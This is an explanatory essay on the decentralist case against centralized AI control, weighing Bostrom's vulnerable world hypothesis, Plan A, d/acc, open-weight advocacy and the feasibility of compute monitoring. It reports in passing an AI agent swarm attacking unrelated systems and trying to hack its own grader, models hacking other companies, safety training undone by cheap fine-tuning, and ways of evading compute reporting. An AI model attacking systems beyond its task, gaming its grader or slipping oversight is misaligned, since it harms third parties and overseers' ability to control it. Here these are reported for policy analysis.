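# The decentralist case that centralized AI control is the greater danger

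## What is the dispute about?

Companies in the United States, China and elsewhere are building artificial intelligence (AI) that writes software, does research and carries out long tasks with little human help. Many people who worry about where this leads want someone to have the power to decide who may have powerful AI. They propose a regulator that can withhold licenses, inspectors who track AI chips, or only one approved developer. Others think this power would be a greater danger than the AI itself, because anyone strong enough to enforce such decisions could also use the AI to rule everyone else. They believe it is better to let AI spread and work on protecting people from its harms.

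Centralized control here means that one body, or a few, decides who may build, hold or run powerful AI. A decentralist thinks such control is a greater danger than the wide spread of AI. A pessimist, in this dispute, doubts that defenses spread across society can contain people who use AI to cause serious harm, or an AI that has escaped its makers.

### Some terms

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer produces the weights by training the model on huge amounts of data, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model. The developer of an open-weight model, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, publishes the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify them. Once thousands of people have copied the file, nobody can recall it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights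 secret and sells access through its own service, as the American company Anthropic does with its Claude models, so it can cut off a customer.

Compute is the hardware and processing needed to train and run AI. Frontier models, the most capable models of their time, need a great deal of it. The blogger Scott Alexander notes in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that most AI chips sit in data centers the size of small cities, and that only a few companies can design such chips and only a few factories can make them. This makes chips much easier to find and count than ideas or files, which is why plans for control so often start with them.

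Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, describes a recent case he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents (programs that act on their own over many steps) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and that had nothing to do with their task. The agents also tried to hack the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Rogue AI is a misaligned system acting outside human control. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm that is more capable but no more misaligned could control the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a November 2026 letter in which the heads of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body,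 told the prime minister that no known method ensures that a model consistently does what its developers want.

In cases of misuse, a person intends the harm. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the British Prime Minister's Office reported that the speed and nature of a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions suggested that the attackers had AI tools, though the investigation was not finished. Amodei's other example is bioterrorism.

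The offense-defense balance is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to defend. Encryption favors defense because scrambling a message takes a fraction of a second, while breaking a good cipher without the key is practically impossible. Nuclear missiles favor offense because no country can count on stopping a large salvo. AI that finds flaws in software could help either side, depending on whether the attacker or the software's owner finds the flaw first.

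### The vulnerable world

Decentralists have to answer an argument about technology in general that is older than today's models. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and gray ones do moderate harm or mix harm with benefit. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care. People also cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

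Bostrom's main illustration is the atomic bomb. Building one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both difficult and expensive to produce. He imagines that physics had turned out differently, and that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Secrecy would fail because other physicists would work out the method, and confiscation would fail because glass, metal and batteries are everywhere. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city whatever the punishment, out of hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity, which is more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

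The hypothesis generalizes from this. If technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He sets the bar for devastation below extinction: an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now, and it has three features:

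- Limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch people and intercept them reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- Limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems when states see their vital security interests at stake.
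- Diverse motivations. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few actors (the "apocalyptic residual") would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Besides giving someone with a grudge the means to cause mass destruction, a technology could lead to disaster by rewarding states for striking first, by rewarding millions of people for small harms that add up, or by carrying a hidden risk that nobody notices until too late. Bostrom names AI as one of several technologies that might create the incentive to strike first. In a note, he describes a race to machine superintelligence in which the leading developer must either launch an unsafe system or give up its lead to someone more reckless.

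Bostrom considers ways to avoid this risk. Halting all technological development would itself be a catastrophe. He estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers by changing people's motives would cut this sort of risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many destroyers a future black ball would require. It could be one person or thousands, and he treats each power of ten as about equally likely. Halving a number moves it by only 0.3 of a power of ten, so the risk falls by about 10% if the uncertainty spans three powers of ten and 5% if it spans six.

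That leaves much stronger policing and much stronger global governance. Bostrom illustrates the policing with an imagined "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. The tag's cameras and microphones send encrypted video and audio to computers, where AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a human "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. Bostrom reckons that if the cost fell to around US$140 per person per year, such a system could monitor the entire world population for less than 1% of world GDP. It might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

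Bostrom is not quite proposing this. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and gives no overall verdict on surveillance or world government. He chose the Orwellian name deliberately, to remind readers how else people could use the system. He warns that surveillance could help despots survive rebellion and let an intolerant majority reach into every part of life. A world government, he adds, would be a single point of failure, because political progress might end if a bad enough ideology or special interest captured it. Even a system kept on standby would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which someone might activate.

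But he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false, and he counts its probability as a reason in favor of both measures. He also doubts that the world can safely wait to build a surveillance system, because that would take years and a black ball might give only days of warning. He writes that some added risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting.

Decentralists can accept one of Bostrom's more modest ideas as a starting point. Under "differential technological development", people slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that the protection arrives first or soon after. Defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, builds a political program largely on speeding up the protective ones. But Bostrom thinks timing cannot solve the problem if protection remains much harder than destruction even once both are mature.

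### What people now propose

Current proposals for AI ask for far less than freedom tags. They fall roughly into three kinds.

Under an international halt or pause, states agree to stop AI development at some level of capability. The best-known recent version is Plan A, which Alexander presents in *Introducing Plan A* and the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out in full. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, move nearly all existing ones into licensed data centers open to each other's inspectors, and raise a shared ceiling on capability step by step. In the mid-2030s, with AIs at the level of top human geniuses, they would pause for about ten years and use those AIs to work out how to make stronger ones safe.

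Under national licensing and testing law, companies still compete, but a government can keep a model off the market if it fails safety tests. Amodei compares this to airplane testing in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. His later plan for pacing the frontier adds limits on the speed of progress and outside evaluators who work inside each company with an employee's access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

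Under a single approved project, a government or group of governments gathers frontier development into one organization and forbids it elsewhere.

The "Manchester Compact" that Britain called for in November 2026 is looser than any of these. The Prime Minister's Office wants the G20 countries to agree that humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and that AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. These principles do not yet give anyone the power to decide who may build AI, though enforcing the last one might.

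The decentralist objection is therefore much stronger against some proposals than others. An auditor working inside Anthropic would not create a tyranny, but a single project with a monopoly on the strongest AI would come much closer to one. Plan A lies somewhere in between, because it leaves many companies in business but lets two governments monitor almost all of their chips.

### The decentralist thesis

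In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) asked who should set the pace under Amodei's plan, and pointed out that Amodei's own company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Karpf was objecting to industry self-regulation, but decentralists ask the same question about governments and treaty bodies. *AISN #27*, from the Center for AI Safety, summarizes the position of Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain and proposed d/acc. Buterin accepts that AI could threaten humanity's existence, but he notes that many of history's worst catastrophes were the deliberate work of rulers such as Stalin and Mao, and he is wary of moving AI development from private labs to public ones.

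The thesis compares two risks, so someone can hold it and still think AI is very dangerous. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten argued that if concentrated political power is a worse problem than advanced AI, then solving AI by concentrating power further is "like unclogging the kitchen sink by burning your house down". The argument depends entirely on that premise.

Suppose, for illustration, that centralized control would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 6%. If a lasting tyranny and an AI catastrophe are equally bad, and only one of them can happen, the decentralist is right only if control adds more than 4 percentage points to the chance of a lasting tyranny. Someone who thinks control would cut the AI risk from 50% to 5% should side with the decentralists only if they think governments are dangerous enough for control to add more than 45 points.

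The case rests on four claims:

1. Centralized control tends toward tyranny. Enforcement takes monitoring and coercion, which serve a dictator as well as a safety inspector. Alexander, who supports Plan A, concedes part of this. As chips and algorithms improve, dangerous AI will come within reach of ordinary university hardware, and he writes that stopping this entirely could require "authoritarian-seeming interventions". Plan A tries to finish its work before that point.
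2. The tyranny could be permanent. Dictators have so far died, lost wars or faced revolts. The claim is that AI could close off these exits and produce lock-in, a state of affairs that nobody can undo.
3. Control does not buy enough safety. An approved developer can make mistakes, and others can hide. Plan A's designers estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and they treat the missing 1.5% as a reason for haste, since a secret project could turn those chips into a decisive military AI after a decade or more.
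4. Distributed defense is good enough. Many separate people and organizations, with good protective technology, can keep the damage from misuse and rogue AI to a level that civilization survives.

These claims come in degrees, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. If control did not improve safety at all, decentralists would be right even if distributed defenses were poor, because control would only add a risk of tyranny. If control worked and distributed defense was sure to fail, a moderate risk of tyranny would probably be worth accepting.

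The comparison should also include the risk of tyranny without centralized control, which is not zero. The AI Futures Project fears concentrated power too, but it expects an unregulated race to produce either that, irreversibly, or extinction. Plan A would make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.

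## Who makes the decentralist case, and where do they disagree?

People with very different views of AI oppose central control of it. Some think AI might kill everyone but still don't trust any government or company to prevent that. Others think the danger is mostly imaginary, so control would take away a lot of freedom and add almost no safety. Decentralists fall roughly into defensive accelerationists, open-source advocates and libertarians. The effective accelerationists (e/acc), who want AI progress to go as fast as possible with little or no steering, are close to the libertarians.

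### Defensive acceleration

In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a "techno-optimist manifesto" calling for more technology, built through markets and capitalism, and attacking fear of progress as an ideology of stagnation. A month later Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, agreed with much of it. He noted that on a chart of life expectancy, the rise over the past century dwarfs even the effect of the world wars, so delaying progress by a decade would do a great deal of harm. But he thinks the direction of progress matters as well as the speed. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, and solar panels became good after people spent decades worrying about the climate and paying for research. He doubts that profit alone would have done either.

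Buterin disagrees most with Andreessen about AI. Most fears about earlier inventions turned out to be wrong, but Buterin thinks AI is a new type of mind that could overtake humans. He argues that a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than any person) would have reason to gather resources and protect itself from people whatever its goal was, and that nobody knows how to make it care about humans in a way that holds up in unexpected situations. He cites a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers on average put the chance that AI kills everyone at 5–10%. He calls the argument speculative, but thinks it has survived enough scrutiny to be worth worrying about.

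Buterin is just as worried about who would do the containing. Rulers of big empires had limited attention and had to rely on local agents, which left room for some freedom, as in the Chinese proverb "the sky is high and the emperor is far away." Buterin thinks AI could remove those limits on rulers. His example of unaccountable control was OpenAI's board, which had fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, that same month. By his account, five people acted on secret information and explained nothing until employees threatened to quit en masse. He complained that too many plans to save the world rely on "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power" and hoping for the best.

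Buterin's alternative is defensive acceleration (d/acc), which he argues would make free societies easier to keep by making defense easier. Switzerland gives its cantons a great deal of power, and Buterin credits its survival to its mountains and good strategy. He calls the open Eurasian steppe the opposite of a governance utopia. He reasons the same way about technology. If computers are harder to hack, police have less need to invade people's privacy to catch hackers, and if vaccines arrive faster, governments have less need to punish people who spread a disease. This is a way around the choice Bostrom poses between mass surveillance and devastation, since a society can watch people less if each person can do less damage.

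Switzerland and the steppe are weak evidence for this. Buterin grants that local strongmen can steal and oppress where the central government is far away, and that defensive technology doesn't work in every domain. But the reasoning about police and vaccines depends on whether the defenses work and whether people can run them without a central operator, rather than on geography.

Buterin also admits that none of this deals with superintelligence. In *My techno-optimism* he describes nine small polls on three social media platforms. They asked whether people would rather see one body (a company, a government or a multinational organization) hold a ten-year monopoly on advanced AI, or see everyone wait ten years. Delay won all nine, seven of them by at least two to one. People who answer Buterin's polls probably dislike monopolies more than most, so the results are weak evidence about the general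 public. But they led him to suggest that a ban on extremely advanced AI research, with compulsory open source for some or all of what stays legal, might be more popular than licensing. He seems to object less to restricting AI than to letting only a few people have it.

However, someone would have to enforce the ban. Buterin writes that only a world government able to find every small group with a few graphics processors could permanently stop superintelligence, and he plainly doesn't want one.

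He also has little faith in the usual decentralist answer, which he calls "polytheistic AI", in which many developers build many AIs and none grows far stronger than the rest. In Ethereum, where he has tried to keep power spread out, the share of the network running one program, Prysm, fell from above 70% to below 45% only through deliberate effort. An AI that improves itself might pull ahead quickly, and once AIs are stronger than humans he sees no force that could restore the balance. Even a stable balance might leave humans as the AIs' pets. He would rather tie AI closely to people, at first through tools that take constant human feedback and later through brain-computer interfaces and perhaps uploaded minds. He concedes that this gets weird. A reader who finds it far-fetched can still share his distrust of monopolies, but needs another answer to superintelligence.

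Buterin has since moved toward more restraint. Bitcoinist reported that in his January 2025 follow-up he wanted strong liability rules and regulatory safeguards alongside protective technology. Francis (2026), in *Crypto Bubble Check*, reported in November 2026 that Buterin backed slowing the race to build data centers. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports that in his latest essay he accepts international oversight and opposes letting one supposedly safe company gain a decisive lead.

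### Open-source advocates

Open-source advocates care most about access. If strong models are open-weight, no company or government can decide alone what AI does or who gets it. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, has for years dismissed the idea that AI will take over the world. He worries that AI assistants will supply most of what people read and hear, and that a handful of companies will control the assistants. In June 2026, Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, called concentration the biggest risk in AI. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard made a similar argument in 2023.

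Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the case in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published on August 10, 2026. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he said centralization worried him more than any of the specific risks others talk about.

He argues that because people want incompatible things, any single superintelligence would have to put some people's values ahead of others'. It could not be benevolent to everyone, however carefully its makers aligned it. He concludes that safety has to come from a balance of power. One person with a superintelligent lawyer would win cases they ought to lose, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. One person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use them to secure their own systems. On this view, the most dangerous scenario is one in which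 a leading lab trains powerful models and keeps them for itself.

The lawyer example favors Zuckerberg's argument more than most real cases would, because the two sides in court have similar powers and a judge decides between them. Masnick (2026) agrees with Zuckerberg about open models in *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI*, but even in court expects an unprecedented legal arms race rather than fairer justice. Equal access helps much less when an attacker needs to succeed only once, as with an engineered disease. For biological risk, Zuckerberg separately wants governments to control dangerous physical materials and speed up cures, and he would change strategy if harmful examples began to appear. Waiting for such examples is reasonable for moderate harms, but it could be too late for one of Bostrom's black balls.

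Zuckerberg also thinks the balance could break if an AI worked on its own efficiency. He thinks it might get 100 times as much intelligence, or more, out of each gigawatt of electricity, so a system with a fraction of the world's compute could outweigh everyone else combined. For example, an AI with 5% of the compute and a hundredfold gain would have more than five times the effective compute of all the others together, if they didn't have the same gain. His remedy is for Meta and like-minded companies to build enough compute to keep up in self-improvement while still devoting most of their compute to people's own goals. But if the gain is that large, the balance depends on who finds the improvement first and how quickly others can copy it. He hopes that several labs will get there at around the same time, and says that labs should coordinate if they see signs of harmful behavior, but he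 doesn't explain who would make them do so.

He also argues that alignment will more or less take care of itself, because billions of people won't adopt agents they can't trust. This seems weak, since wide adoption would show only that the agents had behaved well when users could tell, not that they would behave well once they had the power to do otherwise. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, quoted Anthony Aguirre, head of the AI safety nonprofit Future of Life Institute. Aguirre pointed to at least three recent occasions when AI models, including one of Meta's, had hacked other companies, and asked why Meta thought that it or anyone else could control something far more capable. He wants governments to bring about a pause.

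### Libertarians and e/acc

Libertarians mainly distrust the state, especially when it works closely with big companies. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen called the fear that AI will decide to kill people a category error, arguing that AI is not alive and has no motives of its own. He compared the push for AI regulation to Prohibition, when Baptists campaigned sincerely against alcohol and bootleggers made money from the ban. He expects people who sincerely worry about AI to lend legitimacy to safety rules that create a cartel of approved companies, which start-ups and open-source developers can't challenge.

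Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues for a more general principle he calls "permissionless innovation". He thinks people should be free to try new things by default, and anyone who wants to stop them should have to show serious harm. Licensing reverses this by making developers prove safety first. The principle has a good record where society can repair mistakes, but a pessimist can accept this and still think frontier AI is an exception.

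Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, objects to world government for a reason that would apply even if its officials were honest. When there are many nations, one that adopts a disastrous policy falls behind while the others carry on. If a world government adopted the same policy, no other country would be left to do better. Bostrom similarly calls world government a single point of failure. Hanson has also long doubted that one AI would suddenly outgrow the rest of the economy, so he sees less need for such a body. His argument is strong against a global monopoly but much weaker against licensing in one country, which leaves other countries free to do things differently. Hanson joined Buterin for the *d/acc closing panel* (November 2024) at Devcon, an Ethereum conference.

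Guillaume Verdon, a former Google physicist, is the best-known e/acc thinker. Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon* recounts that he posted as "Based Beff Jezos" until Forbes identified him. Verdon argues from thermodynamics that living things and economies grow by capturing and using energy, and that intelligence helps them capture more. He therefore sees the growth of AI as part of a process much older than humanity. Many in e/acc also trust markets to keep AI useful to people. Even if Verdon is right about the physics, the process may not go well for humans, and Buterin's ozone example suggests that people can sometimes steer technology when they try.

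### Where they part company

Buterin and Verdon argued about this on a podcast released on March 25, 2026 as a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026). Andreessen's investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), reposted it in April as a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). According to Coinlive, Buterin said it would be safer to reach artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can) in eight years than in four. He thought a four-year delay was worthwhile but a 400-year delay was unacceptable, and he wasn't sure humanity could choose the slower path.

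According to a secondhand account in BitcoinEthereumNews' *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?*, Verdon replied that broad, competitive progress spreads power faster than rules can concentrate it. If careful developers slow down to build safeguards, less scrupulous ones may pull ahead.

Verdon and Buterin both oppose a monopoly, so much of their disagreement is about whether speed leads to one. Verdon has a good case if rivals copy each advance within months, because fast progress then leaves many developers near the front. But if each advance helps its owner make the next one sooner, fast progress favors whoever is ahead, as Buterin fears. In the Meta essay, Zuckerberg says both that competitors absorb innovations within months and that self-improvement could let one system outgrow everyone.

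Hardware is a problem for both Buterin's and Verdon's arguments. BitcoinEthereumNews points out that few companies can afford the tens of thousands of chips needed to train a frontier model. The blockchain tools Buterin favors don't give anyone chips, and blockchain votes are often weighted by token holdings, so a rich AI company could buy influence over the system meant to check it. The expense of chips also leaves very few companies in the competition Verdon favors.

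Decentralists disagree most sharply about whether rogue AI is a real danger. Andreessen and LeCun say it is not, and Masnick calls "superintelligence" a marketing term. If they are right, tyranny is easily the greater danger, but their case has little other support if they are wrong. Buterin accepts that the danger is real, so he has the harder task of showing that centralized control would add more danger than it removes. His argument could still hold if new evidence of the danger from rogue AI refuted Andreessen's.

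Andreessen and Thierer want the state to restrict developers as little as possible. In his 2023 essay, Buterin describes d/acc as a kind of libertarianism that accepts some government intervention now to prevent "much worse un-freedom tomorrow". Zuckerberg supports American export controls on chips. He also wants labs to give the government technical staff and early versions of models that are still in training, so that it can fix weaknesses in critical systems. He presents this early access as an alternative to delaying releases, and it might well speed up the fixes. It would also give the state stronger AI than the public has, at least for a while. Zuckerberg worries about government tyranny, so it is odd that he doesn't say who would check how the state uses it.

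They also disagree about companies. Andreessen wants big AI companies to build as fast as they can, as long as the government doesn't shield them from competition. Buterin, who cited OpenAI's board as a warning, considers a corporate monopoly dangerous in its own right. So does Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, who told Chan and Ortutay that Zuckerberg is right about open source but that only Meta would gain if everyone used Meta's systems, even fully open ones. Closing the licensing office could satisfy someone who fears only the state, but Buterin and Lane would still want to know how many companies are left and whether people can do without them.

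### Who stands to gain

Most of these people have a financial or professional stake in the outcome. Hugging Face depends on people sharing models, and LeCun left Meta to found his own AI company. Andreessen's firm invests in technology companies and cryptocurrencies, and Verdon runs Extropic, which develops AI chips. Blockchains such as Buterin's own Ethereum have an important role in his program. Defensive technology also has investors. 80,000 Hours introduced an interview with Buterin by advertising a program that pays founders' living expenses for 12 weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000 in their companies.

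Zuckerberg's motives have attracted the most suspicion. Masnick thinks Zuckerberg began to object to concentrated power only when Meta fell behind in AI, after he had spent two decades doing more than anyone to turn an open web into closed social networks. Masnick's best evidence is Threads, Meta's rival to Twitter. Meta promised to build it on an open standard that lets separate social networks connect, but put that work into "maintenance mode" once Threads had grown. Platformer adds that Meta has lobbied aggressively against state-level AI regulation.

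His record on open models is uneven too. In 2024 he wrote that open source was necessary for a positive AI future, as Fortune (2025) recalled. A year later, in a letter that VentureBeat reproduced, he said Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. In August 2026 he promised to resume releasing "some" open models, and Meta released one the same day.

None of this affects whether a single superintelligence could serve people with conflicting values. That argument is equally good whoever makes it, and Masnick, who trusts Zuckerberg very little, says that the good parts of the essay remain good. Amodei's arguments should also be judged on their merits, though his company might benefit from rules that hold back its rivals. A stake in the outcome does matter where the case relies on someone's word. Whether Meta will publish its next strong model depends on what Zuckerberg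 wants at the time. A plan to keep power spread out through open models needs companies to keep giving away something very expensive after it stops being in their interest.

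## How could controlling AI lead to a tyranny that lasts?

People who want to control AI propose licenses, chip counts and safety tests, not tyranny. Decentralists therefore have to explain both how such measures would lead to tyranny and why it would outlast the worst dictatorships of the past, which mostly fell or softened within a lifetime. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, control of AI might spread into every home and still end at the next election, or a dictator might use AI to rule indefinitely in a country that never licensed a model.

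### Howard's argument

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) gave one of the fullest arguments that control would widen. Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, was responding to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper many of whose authors had ties to OpenAI and Google. The paper proposed safety standards for the most capable models and a supervisor to enforce them, possibly by licensing developers. Howard's argument applies to a future in which AI becomes by far the most powerful technology in history. If progress stalls before then, he thinks such rules would be regrettable but tolerable.

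He reasons roughly as follows:

1. A general-purpose model can do almost anything, so nobody can guarantee that it will never do harm, just as nobody can build a computer that cannot send a blackmail threat. A regulator who insists on safety therefore has to keep the model itself out of people's hands and let them use only a narrow service, such as ChatGPT.
2. The people inside the company still have the full model. They can retrain it, study its weights and use it to build the next one, which makes them far more powerful than anyone outside.
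3. Outsiders who want that power will train their own model or steal one. Howard put the cost of training at about $100 million in 2023, which most governments and big companies could afford. Thieves can use blackmail or bribery, and the weights are easy to copy. Other ambitious people will look for jobs at the AI companies, or in the government departments that make the decisions.
4. To stop all this, regulators have to go far beyond the big developers. Gamers could link their computers over the internet and train a model together, so rules that worked would have to cover every chip and every personal computer.

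Howard concludes that a licensing board could become the most powerful group in the world, and that the surveillance needed to enforce licensing might make even a violent revolt useless.

He is right that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, but regulators don't usually ask for guarantees. Aviation authorities certify aircraft that occasionally crash, because testing makes crashes rare. Only a rule that demanded near-certainty would force everyone to use a narrow service, and that service would have to be very narrow. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a closed OpenAI model through the company's own retraining service, with as few as ten examples and for less than 20 cents.

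Howard's claims about power and theft are also in tension. If stealing or training a model is as easy as he says, the insiders won't have a monopoly for long. His list of people who would end up with full access includes organized crime, governments and anyone who finds the weights on the dark web. That would be bad, since the people left without access would mostly be law-abiding, but too many groups would be powerful for there to be a lasting tyranny. The authorities would have to stop the leaks to create one. So the argument depends mostly on the claim that enforcement must widen, and on whether wider enforcement would succeed.

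### How far would enforcement have to reach?

To support this claim, Howard quotes Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, as saying that exhaustive enforcement through hardware would mean policing citizens' personal computers, which would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". But the quoted passage is about laws against misusing models, including small models and copies of already trained models. Shavit's own proposal covers only large training runs and deliberately excludes personal computers.

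Shavit's system for monitoring AI training has three parts. Chips in data centers occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory. The chips' owner keeps a record of every training run, and inspectors check that these records account for the snapshots from a random sample of chips. Countries that make chips also track each one from the factory, so that nobody can build up a hidden stock. Owners don't have to show anyone their data or models. The system can't stop small-scale training, which Shavit considers a protection against authoritarian inspectors.

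Limiting controls to large facilities has a precedent in nuclear inspections. The same centrifuges can make fuel for reactors or material for bombs, so since 1970 international inspectors have checked what countries do with them. Shavit credits this system with helping to hold the number of nuclear-armed countries to nine while 33 benefit from nuclear power. Aviation regulators can ground an entire fleet, yet no country has become a tyranny because of its aviation authority or its reactor inspectors.

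Nuclear inspection is good evidence that inspection doesn't turn into oppression by itself. But the job gives a nuclear inspector nothing that would help him run a country, while a body that controlled the strongest AI would have a tool for doing so. AI training also gets cheaper every year, whereas people have never been able to enrich uranium at home.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) examines whether home computers could train a frontier model. Computers that train a model together normally share their results after every batch of data. Over a typical home connection, training a model the size of DeepSeek's v3 this way would take about 5,000 years. Researchers have greatly reduced the data sent by letting each computer work alone for up to 500 steps between exchanges and by rounding the numbers more coarsely. These methods reduce quality somewhat,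 but Epoch AI expects bandwidth to stop being the main obstacle. Gathering enough computers is harder. In late 2025, the biggest internet training runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest models. Their scale had grown about 20-fold a year, against fivefold at the frontier, and on those trends they would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks they won't do so this decade.

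So Howard was wrong to say that limits on training compute are impossible to enforce, at least for the most capable models. He may be right about models a few years behind them. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, could have carried out about 2×10<sup>25</sup> operations in 100 days at its peak. That is similar in scale to the training of GPT-4, the best-known frontier model when Howard wrote, and twice the level above which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Regulators can ignore home computers if only the best model in the world is dangerous, but not for very long if a model as good as the best of a few years earlier is dangerous too.

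The strongest evidence for Howard on this point comes from *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development, so he has little reason to exaggerate how intrusive a halt would become. He cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, a single chip would be enough after about ten and a half years at the slower rate, or under three at the faster one. This calculation is very crude, because the trend may not continue that far and one chip may not have enough memory. Faster chips would shorten the time. But Barnett himself writes that control through compute would probably become infeasible once one consumer graphics card was enough to train a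 dangerous model.

He also describes what governments might do before that point. They could start monitoring smaller clusters of chips. Internet providers could look for the traffic patterns of a training run spread over many sites, and intelligence agencies could search for the people behind it. Governments would probably also have to restrict AI research for a halt to last more than a few months, and one way to enforce this is to track researchers and interview them regularly about their work.

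If a dangerous model already exists, the authorities would have to monitor even small clusters of chips. A model that took 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, and nobody knows how to prove to another country that every copy is gone.

Barnett draws the opposite conclusion to Howard's. In his view, governments that act before anyone trains such a model need only monitor large data centers and chip factories, while waiting would make heavy surveillance necessary. This answer seems good for a halt of several years but much weaker for a permanent one, because the cost of training continues to fall unless the research stops too. AI that could do the research itself would also make tracking human researchers far less useful.

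Other writers doubt that the limit to large sites can hold even that long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade. A developer can already split a run among several cloud companies so that each part falls below the reporting threshold. The paper considers the strongest skeptical position to be that of a critic named Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing". Governing it, he says, would therefore take total control of the world's distributed computing infrastructure, which he calls unrealistic at best. If he is right, control is more likely to fail than to become total.

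People do evade existing controls. Gomes reports that American prosecutors broke up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% knew or suspected that employees were using AI tools their organizations had banned. Every evasion gives officials a reason to ask for more power. But the prosecutors caught the smugglers by ordinary means, and this evidence doesn't show any government responding to evasion by watching households.

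A government can also give up on a rule that stops working. Governments never stopped people from copying music at home, and mostly they learned to tolerate it. Howard's use of "must" leaves out this option. Officials would find it much harder to tolerate a model that could help someone cause a pandemic, so the pressure to widen control is greatest where the danger is real. That pressure also grows with time. A five-year pause might end before anyone had to look beyond data centers, but a permanent ban would run into the problem Buterin described, of finding every small group with a few graphics processors.

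### Why past tyrannies ended

Even a government that watched every computer might not last. The best-known analysis of this question is *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophic risks that Bostrom co-edited. Caplan, an economist, distinguishes totalitarian governments, which try to remake how people think and behave, from less ambitious authoritarian ones. Authoritarian governments have often lasted, but the main totalitarian ones, which he holds responsible for more than 100 million civilian deaths, did not.

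The Nazis lost power only because they lost a war, and Caplan thinks Hitler would have ruled for life if he had attacked fewer countries. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, but their successors relaxed the system. Khrushchev released most of the slave laborers, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives, and Gorbachev lost control of his reforms.

Caplan points out that Stalin and Mao were very secure while millions of people starved, and that reform came when conditions were comparatively good, so misery doesn't explain the timing of reform. The new leaders no longer wanted to sacrifice lives and wealth. Caplan thinks the most important reason was that there were freer countries nearby. Senior officials were the most likely to see those countries, and they could tell that people there were richer and happier.

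A dictator can shut the borders so that the next generation of officials never finds this out, as Albania did and North Korea does. But then the country can't borrow foreign ideas, so it falls behind, and eventually its neighbors can remove the regime at little risk to themselves. Caplan concludes that totalitarianism would be far more stable if no free countries were left, either because one government ruled the world or because a few totalitarian states divided it among themselves, as in Orwell's *1984*.

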